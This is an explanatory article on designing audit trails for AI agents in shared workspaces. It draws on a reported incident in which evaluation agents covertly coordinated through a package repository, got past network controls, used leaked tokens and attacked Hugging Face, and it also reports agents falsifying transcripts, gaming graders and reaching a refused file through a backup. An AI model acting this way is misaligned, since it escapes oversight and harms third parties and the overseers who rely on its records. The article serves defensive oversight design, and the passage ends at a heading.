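# Audit trails for AI agents in shared environments: what was tried, what was left behind, and who can inspect it

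## What an audit trail for AI agents is

An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets someone establish afterwards what happened in a system and who was responsible. Banks and hospitals have long kept such trails on their human staff, and AI agents need them for much the same reason. Agents now read, write and delete in the folders, code repositories and online services that people use for work, and when something goes missing or leaks, somebody has to find out how. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on adopting agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), named "accountability gaps" among the risks when it announced the guidance. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*, the guidance also warns that unclear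 or incomplete event records limit what an organisation can see of its own agents.

### The parts of an agent run

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. If a manager asks an agent to tidy up a project folder, it might request a list of the files, open a few documents, move some and delete others, continuing until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness, runs the model, passes on its requests and returns the results. Each request, such as "list the files in this folder" or "delete budget_v2.xlsx", is a tool call.

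The harness usually keeps a transcript of each agent run, which records the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. In the folder example, it might include "budget_v2 looks like an older copy of budget_final, so I can remove it." A shared environment is a folder, repository, workspace or service that several agents or people can read or write. The project folder is one if the manager's colleagues also keep files there, or if a second agent updates the budget every night.

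This set-up can go wrong without an attacker. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a paper on securing a family of open-source agents, Li, Li and Li (2026) describe how a vague request leaves the agent to infer what the user wanted. The agent may then use the user's own permissions to delete the wrong files or send information to the wrong people. A chatbot that misreads the same request gives a poor answer, which the user can ignore.

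### Log, transcript and audit trail

Suppose the agent deleted the wrong budget file on Friday evening. On Monday, a colleague in finance who never dealt with the agent looks for the file.

Engineers keep a debugging log to find faults in their software. It may hold one line per tool call, with the time, the name of the tool and any error. The deletion worked, so an engineer would see nothing unusual in the log. The transcript is for whoever set the task or develops the agent, and is much more useful here because it contains the manager's instruction and the bad guess about the older copy. But it covers only what the harness recorded of a single run, and the operator who holds it may also be able to edit it.

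An audit trail has to serve the colleague in finance, who was not there and may not trust the operator. She needs the transcript, the service log (the record kept by the system the agent acted on, here the file store), and something that links the two. She also needs the name of the person on whose authority the agent acted and some assurance that nobody has changed the records since.

Several recent papers draw this line, with different emphases. *LEDGER* (2026) starts from observability tools, which engineers use to monitor running systems. These tools capture prompts, tool calls, responses and errors, and the paper proposes adding a layer that arranges these records around each claim the agent made. A reviewer could then go from "I removed only duplicates" to the evidence for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises the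 common practice of treating audit as a log stream with a compliance tag. It asks for records that follow a fixed structure, cover every decision, remain usable when some information is missing, and are tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later alteration even if nothing prevents it. The most ambitious of these requirements is covering every decision, which the design can do only for decisions that pass through the architecture. An agent that found another way to act would leave no such record.

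The most exact definition comes from Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*. They separate accountability (an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible) from auditability (the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that) and from auditing, the work of reconstruction itself. Their example is a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A defensible verdict on the case, they argue, has five parts:

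V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding on whether it complied with a stated policy, r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. Any of the five can fail even when the others don't.

| Part of the verdict | The auditor's question | How a record can fail to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| s, action | What happened? | The log shows a database call but omits the query and the data that came back |
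| c, context | In what circumstances? | The log shows the email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version and a person approved the second |
| ν, compliance | Did it break a rule? | The rule requires prior approval, and the record has no field for approvals |
| r, responsibility | Who was behind it? | The log names agent B, which made the call, but not agent A, which gave B the task |
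| σ, integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Someone with access to the database can change entries without trace |

The compliance row rests on a simple formal argument. Every machine-checkable policy requires certain fields. If one of those fields is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it explains how an organisation can log millions of events and still be unable to tell whether anyone approved the email. They also surveyed existing tools and frameworks and found none that covered all five parts. The survey considers only what each paper explicitly specifies or implements, and it gives their own framework full marks, so it is more useful for identifying gaps than for measuring coverage.

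*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) disputes an assumption behind much of this work, that more recording brings more accountability. An exhaustive trace can be unintelligible to the user, unavailable to the person harmed, or useless to the body that could order a remedy. The paper also cites research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can intensify surveillance at work. It instead judges evidence by whether the forum that will use it can question the action and change its consequences. This is surely the better test for the colleague in finance, since a complete record she cannot open does not help her recover her budget. But an operator has to decide what to record before knowing who will ask. In the largest case so far, the first to ask was a company that had no part in running the agents.

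### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the public internet. From 8 July they used a shared package repository, an internal service for installing software, as a message board, and got past the controls on internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging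 Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents they were or which model drove them. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it apparently one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. According to its technical report, OpenAI had looked into alerts about agent activity on its own network on 27 June and 5 July. A further alert on 19 July started the inquiry through which OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July. It disclosed the connection publicly the next day.

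### How agents differ from human users

Much of what auditors know about human users also applies to agents, but agents can leave far more material to examine. Hugging Face worked from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, left by an intrusion that moved through its clusters over a weekend. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", so there may have been more. That is too much to read line by line in an emergency, so Hugging Face had AI agents analyze the log and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. There was even more material on OpenAI's side, where Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also left most of the reading to AI agents, and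 sometimes took a while to catch the agents' mistakes.

Agents also hand work to other agents. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch sub-agents, which take over part of a task and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In July the agents delegated without that tool. One sent hundreds of assignments over the message board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. When people delegate, an investigator can ask an employee who gave the order. After an agent run ends, the investigator has only the records and perhaps the chance to question another copy of the model. In this case OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so investigators could not question a copy.

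A conventional program that cannot reach a file typically stops with an error message, whereas an agent may look for another way. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI inadvertently gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on linked documents and the agent had no internet access to fetch them. The agent reasoned at length, tried to get out through the package repository, failed, and left a file there in the process. A record of outcomes alone would show only an unfinished spreadsheet. An auditor who checked only the expected steps would also miss the attempt and the file. Agents seem to take such detours mostly when the intended route is closed. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's July evaluation, about 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

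The harness can save an agent's chain of thought, which gives auditors a written record of reasoning that they wouldn't have for an employee. OpenAI found the models in this incident "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. A chain of thought can settle questions that tool calls leave open, such as whether a deletion was a mistake. It is weaker evidence of what happened, since a model can write that it will delete one file and then delete another. *LEDGER* cites research on whether models' explanations are faithful to their behaviour, and concludes that an audit record must include the observed actions. Transcripts also need checking, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified small parts of theirs.

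### Why sharing makes it harder

In the project folder, one agent writes a note in the budget that row 14 duplicates row 9. That night a second agent, run by another department, reads the note and deletes row 14. In the morning an employee re-sorts the sheet. The note was wrong, but the current file doesn't show this sequence of events. The first agent's transcript contains the note but not the deletion, and the second agent's contains the deletion and the text of the note, though perhaps not its author. The file store received changes from both agents and the employee but has no record of their reasons.

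*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent records, judges harm by the whole sequence of steps: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted, and where the command ran. On this view, an audit system must preserve those steps in order. In a shared environment, the sequence also includes steps taken by other people's agents, so one operator's records may hold only a small part of it.

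OpenAI's package repository, which it had set up for installing software, became this kind of environment by accident. On 12 May an agent in training wrote a note into it, asking for a file it lacked. The next day other agents began to find similar notes, which over time grew into a message board. One agent's output had become another's input, and because the agents shared credentials, the account name on an entry did not identify its writer. To explain which agents had influenced which, Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages back to the runs that wrote and read them.

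Material can cross between users without such ingenuity. Nian and colleagues cite work showing that an agent serving several people through a shared store can reuse one person's material for another. The log itself is also exposed, because it often stores what an agent has read. One failure case Li and colleagues list is hostile content that distorts the logs and stays in long-term storage, where later sessions can reuse it.

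An audit trail for agents in shared environments has to show what the agent tried, what it left behind and who can inspect the records. Attempted actions include everything the agent requested, whether it succeeded, failed or was refused. What the agent leaves behind includes side effects, which are changes beyond the result the user asked for, and residual artefacts, which are files, notes, accounts, credentials or processes that persist after the run ends. The provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use, usually hold the transcripts, while the people whose systems the agent touched hold only their own logs. In July that division caused a delay. Hugging Face had records of thousands of events but did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI had the transcripts but had not connected them with the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about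 Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

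## Where an agent's action is recorded, and under whose name

Tomas, who manages the project, and Ines, his colleague in finance, share the project folder from the earlier examples with two agents. Agent A works for Tomas, and agent B belongs to the finance department and updates the budget every night. At 16:40 on Friday 2 October, Tomas asks agent A to tidy the folder. Two minutes later, agent A opens budget_final.xlsx, finds the same supplier and amount in rows 9 and 14, and deletes row 14 as a duplicate. But the supplier had sent two invoices, and on Monday Ines notices that one is missing.

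The request to delete the row passes through several pieces of software on its way to the file, and each can keep its own record. These records cover different things and may also list the edit under different names, which is more awkward for Ines.

### One edit, four records

The harness passes the model's tool call to the file store. In some organisations the call goes first to a gateway, a separate service that checks tool calls against rules and forwards the ones it allows. The file store then changes the file and adds an entry to its service log. Monitoring software on the machine where the agent runs collects host and network telemetry, which covers the programs that start there and the connections they open.

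| Capture point | What it records about the edit | What it misses | Identity it writes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tomas's instruction, the agent's reasoning if kept, the call to delete row 14, the reply that the file is saved | Anything that happens outside the tool calls; changes by Ines or agent B | Agent A, run 7f3c |
| Gateway | The request, the rule that applied, the decision to allow it | Requests that take another route; usually the reason for the edit | The agent's registered name, or just the credential it presented |
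| File store's service log | A new version of budget_final.xlsx at 16:42:08 | The instruction and the reasoning; requests that never arrived | The account to which the credential belongs |
| Host and network telemetry | A program on the agent's machine connected to the file store and sent some data | Which file and which row, if the connection is encrypted | A machine, a process and an operating-system user |

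Only the harness records both Tomas's instruction and the agent's reasoning about the duplicate, so anyone who wants to know why the row disappeared has to start there. But its record has gaps. An agent can start a program that keeps running after the tool call has returned, and nothing the program does later appears as a tool call. In the full version of the outside review of the July incident (METR, 2026), a background program launched by one agent wrote to the message board many hours later, after the last entry in that agent's transcript, so the transcript showed the launch but not the message. An agent with enough control over its own machine can also falsify entries. Wijk and colleagues found small cases of this in roughly 7% of the transcripts, which is reason enough to want a second record from outside that machine.

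A gateway can record the calls that pass through it. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks it designed its controls to address. Its agents under test could reach outside material in two controlled ways, through a cache of web pages or through the package repository that they turned into a message board. In July the agents got out through the repository, so even a complete log of the web cache would have missed that traffic. Some policy layers also check only part of what passes through them. In the auto-review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model examines tool calls before they run, but only those that need elevated permissions. Agent A already had permission to edit the budget, so this kind of check would probably not have covered the deletion of row 14.

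The file store's service log covers everyone who changes the folder, whether Tomas, Ines or either agent, and the file store writes it without help from the agents. That makes it the best single source on what happened to the file. But an entry may show only that the file changed, in which case Ines needs the stored versions to find the missing row.

Telemetry is the crudest of these records, but it can give the first warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, in which a program tries one network entrance after another to see which are open. Responders linked the activity to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the repository as a message board. The alert of 19 July was for unusual identity-related requests associated with the repository's internal roles. In both cases the responders had to work out for themselves which evaluation was behind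 the activity. OpenAI has since begun installing more sensors on individual machines and setting a common monitoring baseline across its research systems.

### What a usable record contains

To follow the edit from Tomas's instruction to the missing row, a reviewer needs eleven pieces of information. For an edit that took the normal route, they can come from the harness, the gateway and the file store. A complete record might look like this:

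| Field | Value for this edit | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent A | Harness |
| Run | 7f3c | Harness |
| Model and configuration version | Model 5.2, system prompt 14, tool set 6 | Harness |
| Delegated by | Tomas, at 16:40: "Please tidy the project folder" | Harness |
| Credential | Token 88d1, issued to agent A on behalf of Tomas, valid for this folder | Gateway |
| Target | budget_final.xlsx, version 31 | File store |
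| Arguments | Delete row 14 | Harness |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 12: agents may edit files in this folder | Gateway |
| Outcome | Success, file saved as version 32 | File store |
| Time | Requested 16:42:07, saved 16:42:08 | Gateway and file store |
| Preceding step | Step 11 of run 7f3c, in which the agent read version 31 | Harness |

Ines can learn from this record that Tomas asked for a general tidy-up, that a rule allowed the agent to edit the budget, and that version 31 still contains her invoice. The decision and the outcome need separate fields because a gateway can allow a call that then fails.

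An auditor needs the configuration version as well as the model's name, because the same model can behave very differently under another system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task) or another harness. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex instead of the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for research.

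An agent's name should come from the harness or an identity system, because a name it gives itself proves very little. The agents on OpenAI's message board chose their own names. According to Wijk and colleagues, the one that set up the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task introduced itself under a name that also began with PHASEONE.

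Timestamps matter most when several agents work at once. The transcripts in the July investigation had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR explains that the investigators estimated the missing times by finding moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the other actions between those points. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so they could check the method.

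In a shared folder, the best explanation for one agent's edit may be in another agent's run. For example, agent A might have deleted row 14 because of a note from agent B. The record above therefore includes the version of the file that agent A read. A reviewer can look up version 31 in the service log, find which account saved the note in that version or an earlier one, and continue from there. This works only if the account can be traced to a particular agent.

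### Service accounts, user tokens and delegated tokens

The identity recorded in a service's log depends on the credential the agent presents. A credential is anything software uses to prove its right to act, such as a password, a key or a token (here, a short string that a service issues and later accepts as proof).

An organisation can give the agent a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. The log would then record the edit under a name like "project-assistant". If only agent A uses the account, Ines can tell that an agent made the edit, but not that it was working for Tomas. If agent B uses the account too, she can't even tell which agent it was.

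The agent can instead borrow the user's own token. This is convenient because the agent can open whatever Tomas can, but if the agent deleted row 14, the log would show that Tomas did it. Ines would ask him about it, and he would truthfully answer that he never touched the row. An organisation that relied on such a log to investigate a leak could accuse the wrong person.

The account holder named in a log may have no connection with the agent. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face tokens that other people had left exposed on the internet, six on 26 May and 14 on 10 July, and used some of them to act on the platform. A service log that recorded only the account name would attribute those actions to the tokens' owners.

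A delegated token avoids much of this confusion because it identifies both parties. Tomas signs in, and an identity service issues a token that identifies agent A as acting on his behalf, perhaps only in this folder and only for an hour. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access to online services, has an extension called Token Exchange that supports this. The token lists the user as the subject and the agent in a separate actor field. If agent A delegates part of the job to a sub-agent, a new token can list the sub-agent as the current actor and agent A as the previous one. The file store must still write both the subject and the actor to its log. If it records only the subject, Ines can't tell from the log whether Tomas or an agent acted.

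Even then, the token shows only that Tomas let agent A edit files in the folder. To judge whether "tidy the folder" included deleting a row of the budget, Ines needs to read his instruction in the transcript. She needs a run identifier to get from the service log to the right transcript.

The harness creates this identifier when a run starts and sends it with every request, and the gateway and the file store copy it into their own entries. For telemetry, the operator can start each run in a separate container (an isolated environment for running software) and label it with the same identifier. Without this identifier, a reviewer has to match entries by file name and time. That may work when runs are far apart, but if Tomas starts agent A twice and both runs edit the budget within a minute, every entry has the same user, agent and file.

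The run identifier is harder to maintain between organisations. If another company operates the file store, that company must agree to accept and keep the identifier. It also needs a way to check that the identifier is genuine, because an agent could send one that belongs to a different run. An identity service can solve this by putting the identifier inside the signed token.

### The shared credential at OpenAI

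Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the company's package repository "by design". That credential already let agents write files, so they did not have to exploit a vulnerability to create the first message board in May.

Notes appeared under the same account name whichever agent wrote them, so attribution seems to have been lost, although OpenAI does not describe it that way. Sharing also makes revoking the credential, the usual response to misuse, less practical because it cuts off every workload that depends on it.

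OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had taken over the repository. It was still unclear who wrote what after that. Agents set up a new board on 8 July, and the outside investigators identified who wrote its messages by searching the transcripts for the text.

In a test on 100 randomly chosen messages, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact tool call for 93. For most of the other seven, it found an agent that was probably responsible, but not the action.

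This good result depended on having the right transcripts. In an earlier round, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace 3 to an author. OpenAI later searched the same set in more detail and traced 6. If each repository entry had included a reliable run identifier, the investigators could have looked up the authors directly and known from the start which transcripts to ask for.

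### What Microsoft 365 and GitHub record

The record of agent A's edit requires a system designed with an audit in mind. Most organisations will instead depend on what their workplace software already logs. The documentation for Microsoft 365 and for GitHub, a service for storing and developing code, describes their records of agent activity in some detail.

Suppose the project folder is in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, and agent A is one of Microsoft's Copilot agents. If the organisation has auditing switched on, an interaction with the agent produces an audit record without further set-up. According to Microsoft, the record contains the user, time and application, and the agent's identifier, name and version. It can also include the model's name, version and provider. For each file, the record can show whether the agent read, created or modified it, whether the action succeeded, and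 which policy, if any, blocked or restricted access. One field marks files in which Microsoft detected instructions planted to mislead the AI.

This covers a good part of the eleven fields, but the deletion of row 14 would presumably appear only as a modification of budget_final.xlsx. Tomas's instruction would be missing too, because in Microsoft's example the record of a conversation identifies each message and marks it as a prompt or a response, but doesn't include the text. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, an administrator can use a separate data-security product that, according to Microsoft's documentation, "attempts to retrieve the chat text". According to an undated Microsoft training page, the audit details also don't identify the device, and Microsoft doesn't support auditing of interactions with Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts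 are off.

The same training page states that the logs leave out changes to Copilot's settings, but Microsoft's newer documentation lists them as included. Because such documentation ages quickly, practical tests are useful. For *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (February 2026), Asböck searched the logs for administrative changes he had made himself. He found entries for blocking one agent and for disabling third-party agents, but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when he had blocked them. An administrator who relied on a general statement that the logs cover agents would not have known about this gap. Asböck tested changes to settings rather than edits to files, and Microsoft may have closed the gap since.

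Newer tools seem to record individual steps as well. *Control 3.1*, a third-party guide to Copilot auditing, lists separate operations for invoking an agent and for executing a tool in Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. Microsoft charges by use for audit records of interactions with non-Microsoft AI applications, so if agent A comes from another supplier, an administrator has to turn on billing first. An organisation that hasn't done so may find that the records are missing only when it looks for them.

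Suppose now that the folder is a code repository and agent A is GitHub's agent. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four main fields: the action, such as creating a pull request (a proposal to change the code), a marker that the actor is an AI agent, the person who started the event, and an identifier for the agent session. This is close to what a delegated token should achieve, since the entry connects the agent with Tomas and the session identifier leads to the run.

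These events show what the agent did on GitHub but not the conversation behind it. Since July 2026, companies have been able to collect that too. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced access to prompts, responses and tool calls, both from agents on GitHub's servers and from Copilot in programming tools on a developer's machine. The feature is limited to enterprises that manage their users' accounts centrally or, according to the documentation, store their data in a chosen region. Once a company turns it on, it can have the records sent continuously to its own system or request the last 48 hours of them.

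Each streamed record contains a request or a response, the user's identifier and the time. If the content is too long for the one-megabyte limit, GitHub cuts it and marks the record as truncated. The documented fields do not include the session identifier that appears in the audit log, though the content itself might contain it. If it doesn't, a reviewer trying to connect a pull request with its prompt may have to match them by user and time.

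Both companies describe their own agents in more detail than anyone else's. If Tomas gave his personal GitHub token to an agent from another supplier, GitHub would probably record the agent's changes as his, since nothing in the token shows that an agent is using it. Administrators can find agent activity in the audit log with a filter that matches the name "Copilot".

### OpenTelemetry and an IETF draft

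Microsoft records the agent in a field called "AgentId", and GitHub records the session in one called "agent_session_id". A company that uses both, along with agents of its own, has to map their fields to each other before it can follow one task across its systems. Two efforts to define common fields began from different needs, and neither is settled.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, which records the start and end of one operation and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names and fields for spans that record creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Agent A's tidy-up would be one invocation span containing a span for each tool call, including the one that deleted row 14. A shared conversation identifier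 can link related spans. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires this identifier on every span so that its product can group them by session.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry marks them as in development, and Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive versions. One version renamed the field for the model's provider, and a later one split the span for invoking an agent into two kinds. To avoid breaking existing software, OpenTelemetry advises tools built on older versions not to switch by default, so two tools that follow the conventions may use different names for the same thing. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, considers the core fields for chat ready for production dashboards but describes those for agents as still evolving. OpenTelemetry, however, also labels its page for ordinary model calls as in development.

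The bigger problem for an audit is that the conventions do not cover who authorised an agent and under what limits. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that they suit a developer, who can use the fields for an agent's identifier, name and version to trace a fault to a particular build. The criticism seems fair, although OpenTelemetry set out to help engineers monitor systems and a company can add its own fields. According to OpenObserve, recording prompts and responses is also optional, so a company could follow the conventions and still have no copy of Tomas's instruction.

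*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) starts from the auditor's perspective. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual submission and has no official standing. Its heading lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027, and its notice allows it to be cited only as "work in progress". A supplier who claims to comply with an "IETF standard" based on this draft would mislead its customers.

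As a design, it is still worth comparing with OpenTelemetry. Every record must have twelve fields, including the agent, its software version, the session, the type of action and its details, the outcome, the time and the previous record. One field states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added this because a record written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. If a gateway or another observer wrote the record, a further field must identify that observer. If that field is absent, the reader is to assume that the agent recorded itself. This field could tell Ines whether an entry about row 14 came from agent A's own software or from a separate service.

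The draft also grades how firmly a system has established the agent's identity, from L0, where the agent has no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both sides have verified each other and monitoring continues. A self-chosen name like PHASEONE10841 would by itself only qualify as L0. Such a grade is useful in any audit format, because readers can't tell from an agent's name in a record whether anyone has checked it.

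The mandatory fields also have gaps. None names the person who delegated the task, although the draft has a separate record type for delegation. Recording the model is optional. The link to the previous record stays within one session, so it would not lead from agent A's deletion to a note by agent B. To protect privacy, Sharif also prefers to store a hash of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from data, and a reader can use it to confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recover the original from it. (The draft also links records with hashes so that later changes can be detected.) If only a hash of agent A's instruction survived, Ines could check a copy that Tomas gave her, but if he had none, she could not find out what he had asked for.

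For a company that needs to choose now, OpenTelemetry is probably the safer basis, since monitoring products already support it. The company would have to add fields for the credential, the policy decision and the person who delegated the task, and make sure the run identifier also reaches the file store's log. Sharif's draft is a helpful checklist for those additions, but it is a risky format to adopt because it may lapse in February.

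## Recording what the agent tried

While tidying the project folder, Agent A made 40 tool calls, one of which deleted row 14. Of the 40, 31 completed. The gateway refused 4 under its rules, the file store denied 3, 1 ended in an error and 1 never received a reply.

A log of completed actions would contain 31 entries and look like an uneventful tidy-up. It would omit nine calls, six of which were attempts to access the same restricted folder, Salaries, next to the project folder. Ines may not need to see those attempts to find her invoice, but the person responsible for the salary data would want to know about them.

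Records of failed attempts can also be reassuring. In July, one of OpenAI's agents obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine and used them to request much broader access. OpenAI says those requests were denied. Logging denials lets a company show where an intruder stopped, instead of having to guess from the absence of entries in a log of successes.

### Two entries for every call

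The harness can capture all 40 calls by writing two entries for each:

1. The model requests an action, such as deleting row 14.
2. The harness numbers the request and sends a first entry to the log store, with the run, time, type of request, target and arguments.
3. The log store confirms that it has saved the entry. Only then does the harness pass the request on to the gateway.
4. The gateway applies its rules. If it allows the call, the file store carries it out or declines.
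5. The harness writes a second entry under the same number, with the outcome.

For row 14, the first entry would read "call 12, 16:42:07, delete row, budget_final.xlsx version 31, row 14" and the second "call 12, 16:42:08, completed, saved as version 32". Five outcomes cover the whole run:

| Outcome | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 31 | Delete row 14 of the budget |
| Refused by policy | 4 | List the files in Salaries, which a gateway rule forbids |
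| Denied by the service | 3 | Copy a file out of Salaries, which the agent's token does not cover |
| Error | 1 | Rename a file, but the new name is too long |
| No outcome known | 1 | Move minutes_july.docx to the archive, but the connection drops before the reply |

The harness has to store the first entry before the action runs because a run can break off at any point. If the harness wrote only after each call, the dropped connection might leave no trace of a request that may well have moved the minutes. With the first entry, Tomas knows to look for the file in both places. He also knows not to simply tell the agent to try again, which is harmless for a move but could enter an invoice twice.

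Interruptions of this kind were common in July. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. Some agents also seem to have crashed their own machines while experimenting. First entries in a log store outside the container should survive both resets and crashes.

Nian and colleagues note that a gap in a record can mean either that a step did not happen or that nobody recorded it. They suggest explicitly marking the beginning and end of each phase of a run, and regard the measurement as unsolved. Paired entries resolve this ambiguity for individual calls that go through the harness.

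*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit component for agents that writes entries before an action, after it and on errors. Yu says it should log each call's parameters, but the first entry in the code sketch holds only the time, session, function name and phase. For row 14, that entry would record "delete row" but not which file or row. Yu's example for a call to a model also lists the audit component after the authorisation and rate-limit checks. If the software runs them in that order, a call that fails a check presumably never reaches the audit component, even though Yu wants violations logged. To record every attempt, the component has to write its first entry before any of the checks run.

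An organisation must also decide what agents can do when the log store is down. Stopping every agent gives the most complete record but may halt a lot of ordinary work. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading ordinary files but hold back any call that changes, sends or deletes something.

### Why the kind of failure matters

Merging the last four outcomes into "failed" would hide the difference between a refusal by the gateway and a denial by the file store. A refusal means that the organisation's own rule worked, while a denial means that the request had already got past the gateway. Agent A's three denials therefore point to a gap in the gateway rule, which stopped agents from listing, searching and opening Salaries but did not cover copying.

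Real systems don't always show whether a request was blocked or was simply malformed. After OpenAI rebuilt its package repository in early July, it restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the repository returned HTTP code 400 ("bad request"). The code could mean that the new restriction had worked or that the agent had phrased the request badly. The outcome entry should therefore keep the service's original code next to the category.

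Some calls also have to wait for a person to approve them. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and marks each as allowed, blocked or pending. Aegis records a later approval as a separate event. A "pending" entry belongs between the two entries, because a call awaiting approval has no outcome yet. Without the pending entry, a reviewer could not distinguish a call that a person approved from one that passed automatically.

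### A refusal and then another route

Here are agent A's six tries at Salaries, and the call that came next:

| Call | Time | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16:43:10 | List the files in Salaries | Refused by policy |
| 22 | 16:43:14 | Open Salaries/rates_2026.xlsx | Refused by policy |
| 23 | 16:43:19 | Search Salaries for "rates" | Refused by policy |
| 24 | 16:43:25 | Copy Salaries/rates_2026.xlsx to the project folder | Denied by the service |
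| 25 | 16:43:31 | Create a link to Salaries/rates_2026.xlsx | Denied by the service |
| 26 | 16:43:36 | Show a preview of Salaries/rates_2026.xlsx | Denied by the service |
| 27 | 16:44:20 | Read backup_march.zip in the project folder | Completed |

Tomas had made the backup in March and forgotten that it contained a copy of the salary file. Call 27 broke no rule, since agent A was allowed to read everything in the project folder. In a log of completed actions, it looks like any other read. Even a log with all 40 calls may not help if it stores refusals separately from completed calls. Only someone who reads calls 21 to 27 in order can see that the agent failed to get the salary file from one place and then got it from another.

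Software can look for such sequences. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an audit that compares each call with a plan of the task, using fixed rules and no AI model. When a call fails a check, the audit stores the values in it, such as a file name. For the next 30 seconds, it flags, but does not block, any call that reuses one of them. This method would flag call 24, which came 11 seconds after call 22 and named the same file. It would miss call 27, because the backup's name has nothing in common with the salary file's name and 44 seconds had passed since the last denial.

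A longer window would catch more, but it would also include more coincidences, and no window of practical length would have been enough in July. About 35 hours passed between the three failed attempts of 6 July and the first successful connection to the public internet, shortly after midnight on 8 July. The later connection came from agents in cybersecurity tests, which had resumed only on 7 July, so the two events probably belong to different runs. A reviewer would have had to link them by the service involved, rather than by run or time. On the night of 9 July, however, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that later found a way past them during the same run.

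*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, has a sample log entry that links attempts in another way. The entry connects each tool call to the session, the agent's current plan, the permission token and the policy decision. An investigator could then search for the calls an agent made with a certain token after changing its plan. For agent A, that search would return call 27 if the harness had detected the change of plan.

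### The failed attempt of 8 May

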